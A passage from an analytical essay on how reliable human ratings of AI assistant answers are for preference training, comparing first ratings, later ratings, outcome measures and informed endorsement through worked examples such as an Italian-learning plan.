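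The measure of inconsistency is also questionable because it does not test whether people change their minds. For each theme, such as self-harm, the researchers compared how widely a person's scores varied with how widely random sets of that person's scores varied. A rater who gives five requests about self-harm 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they range from innocent to dangerous will look inconsistent, even if she would give the same scores next month, while a rater who gives all five a 90 as soon as he recognizes the topic will look perfectly consistent.

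Li and colleagues chose requests with a range of harm levels, which gave careful raters good reason to vary their scores. They also aimed for 64% of the requests to be near the middle of the range, where a small change in the average can reverse the verdict. The figure would probably be lower for a more ordinary set of requests.

PluriHarms contains ratings of requests, not of answers that anyone used, so it is not direct evidence of how first ratings relate to later value. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably judge clear differences in quality consistently. The PRISM cases support the more modest conclusion that a single score can't show whether it reflects a stable opinion. The researchers recommend having each person rate 5–8% of the items twice, which would raise the cost by about the same percentage.

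However, a preference that changes with the circumstances is not always arbitrary. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that changing people's beliefs about what an AI agent could do changed their preferences about its behaviour. Someone who learns that a robot often falls on stairs has a good reason to prefer that it take the lift.

### Four measures of the same Italian course

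A later rating is only one possible measure of experienced value. Researchers could also record feelings over time, use an outcome measure, or try to estimate *informed endorsement*, the judgment a person would make if they knew how each option would turn out and had time to think about what they wanted.

Suppose a man moving to Bologna asks for a plan to learn Italian in an hour a day for eight weeks. One plan uses films and songs but ends with a dull week of verb tables. The other uses grammar drills but ends with a cheerful evening of conversation with a tutor.

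| Measure | Films and songs | Grammar drills | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling over time (average from −5 to 5, times 56 hours) | 2 × 56 = 112 | 0.5 × 56 = 28 | Films |
| Later rating on the last day, out of 5 | 3.6 | 4.4 | Drills |
| Outcome measure (grammar test) | 61% | 74% | Drills |
| Informed endorsement | Would choose it | Would reject it | Films |

He mainly wants to follow the conversation at dinner with his partner's family, and he would understand more of it after the films. If he knew this, he would choose the films despite the lower test score. If he also rated the films higher on first reading, researchers would find a reversal using the later rating or the grammar test, but not using either of the other measures.

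Each measure has a limitation. The total for feelings covers only the eight weeks of study, not the years of dinners afterwards. The later rating depends too much on the evening with the tutor. The test measures grammar accurately, but a listening test would have been more relevant.

Informed endorsement can take all of this into account, so it is probably the best standard in principle. It is also the hardest to measure, because the man can follow only one of the plans before he moves. Researchers could randomly assign learners to the two plans, record what happened to both groups, and show the results to new learners before asking which plan they would choose. Even then, the choice might depend on which results they saw first. And for decisions that change a person's values, like the violinist's, researchers would have to decide whether to use her judgment from before the advice or from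 after her values changed.

### What first ratings get right

When people read an answer for pleasure, as with a poem, a later rating can be less accurate than the first. Someone who asked about octopuses to pass the time on a train may give the answer a low score a month later because she has forgotten it, even though it made her journey more enjoyable.

A first rating is also unaffected by luck. The woman planning her wedding could judge the advice about the tent before she knew whether it would rain. She had no decision to defend yet, and there had been little time for the advice to change her standards. Baron and Hershey argue that information available only after a decision is irrelevant to how good the decision was, and a person giving a first rating has none of that information.

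This helps only if she can judge the risks. If the assistant had said the chance of rain was 5% when the forecast was 40%, she might have rated the answer just as highly. For advice about uncertain events, the best judge may be someone who has checked the facts but does not know the result. Before the wedding, a developer could give raters the forecast or ask a meteorologist to rate the answer. These raters would know the risks better than an ordinary first rater, without the hindsight of a later one.

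### Which comparisons survive

Even if people partly construct their values when asked, some comparisons between answers are still reliable. In Ariely and colleagues' experiments, an arbitrary number changed how much people would pay, but hardly anyone preferred the worse of two similar products. Similarly, people should prefer a travel plan with the correct opening hours to an otherwise identical plan with the wrong ones, however researchers word the question.

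Changes in average scores are less reliable. A drop from 4.4 to 3.9 between reading and use could come from a different question or a different starting point. It is safer to compare two randomly assigned groups that answer the same question at the same time, because anything arbitrary about the question should affect both groups similarly. Outcomes such as time and money don't depend on a question's wording, although people still have to decide which outcomes matter.

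Trade-offs between different qualities can also be arbitrary. Ariely and colleagues asked people to choose between listening to an unpleasant noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. People who had first considered one minute of noise would accept an average of 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would accept 162 seconds. People's judgments of how much warmth in an answer makes up for a missing detail may be just as arbitrary.

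Researchers could identify the reliable comparisons by asking for later ratings in two different wordings and keeping only the pairs of answers whose order stays the same. If 70 of 100 pairs keep their order, and first ratings contradict that order in 10 of them, the reversal rate is 14%. With only one wording, researchers would also count the 30 pairs whose order depends on the wording. First ratings would contradict the later order in about 15 of those, and the reversal rate would appear to be 25%. But the additional reversals may not be mistakes in the first ratings, because in those 30 pairs there may be no better answer.
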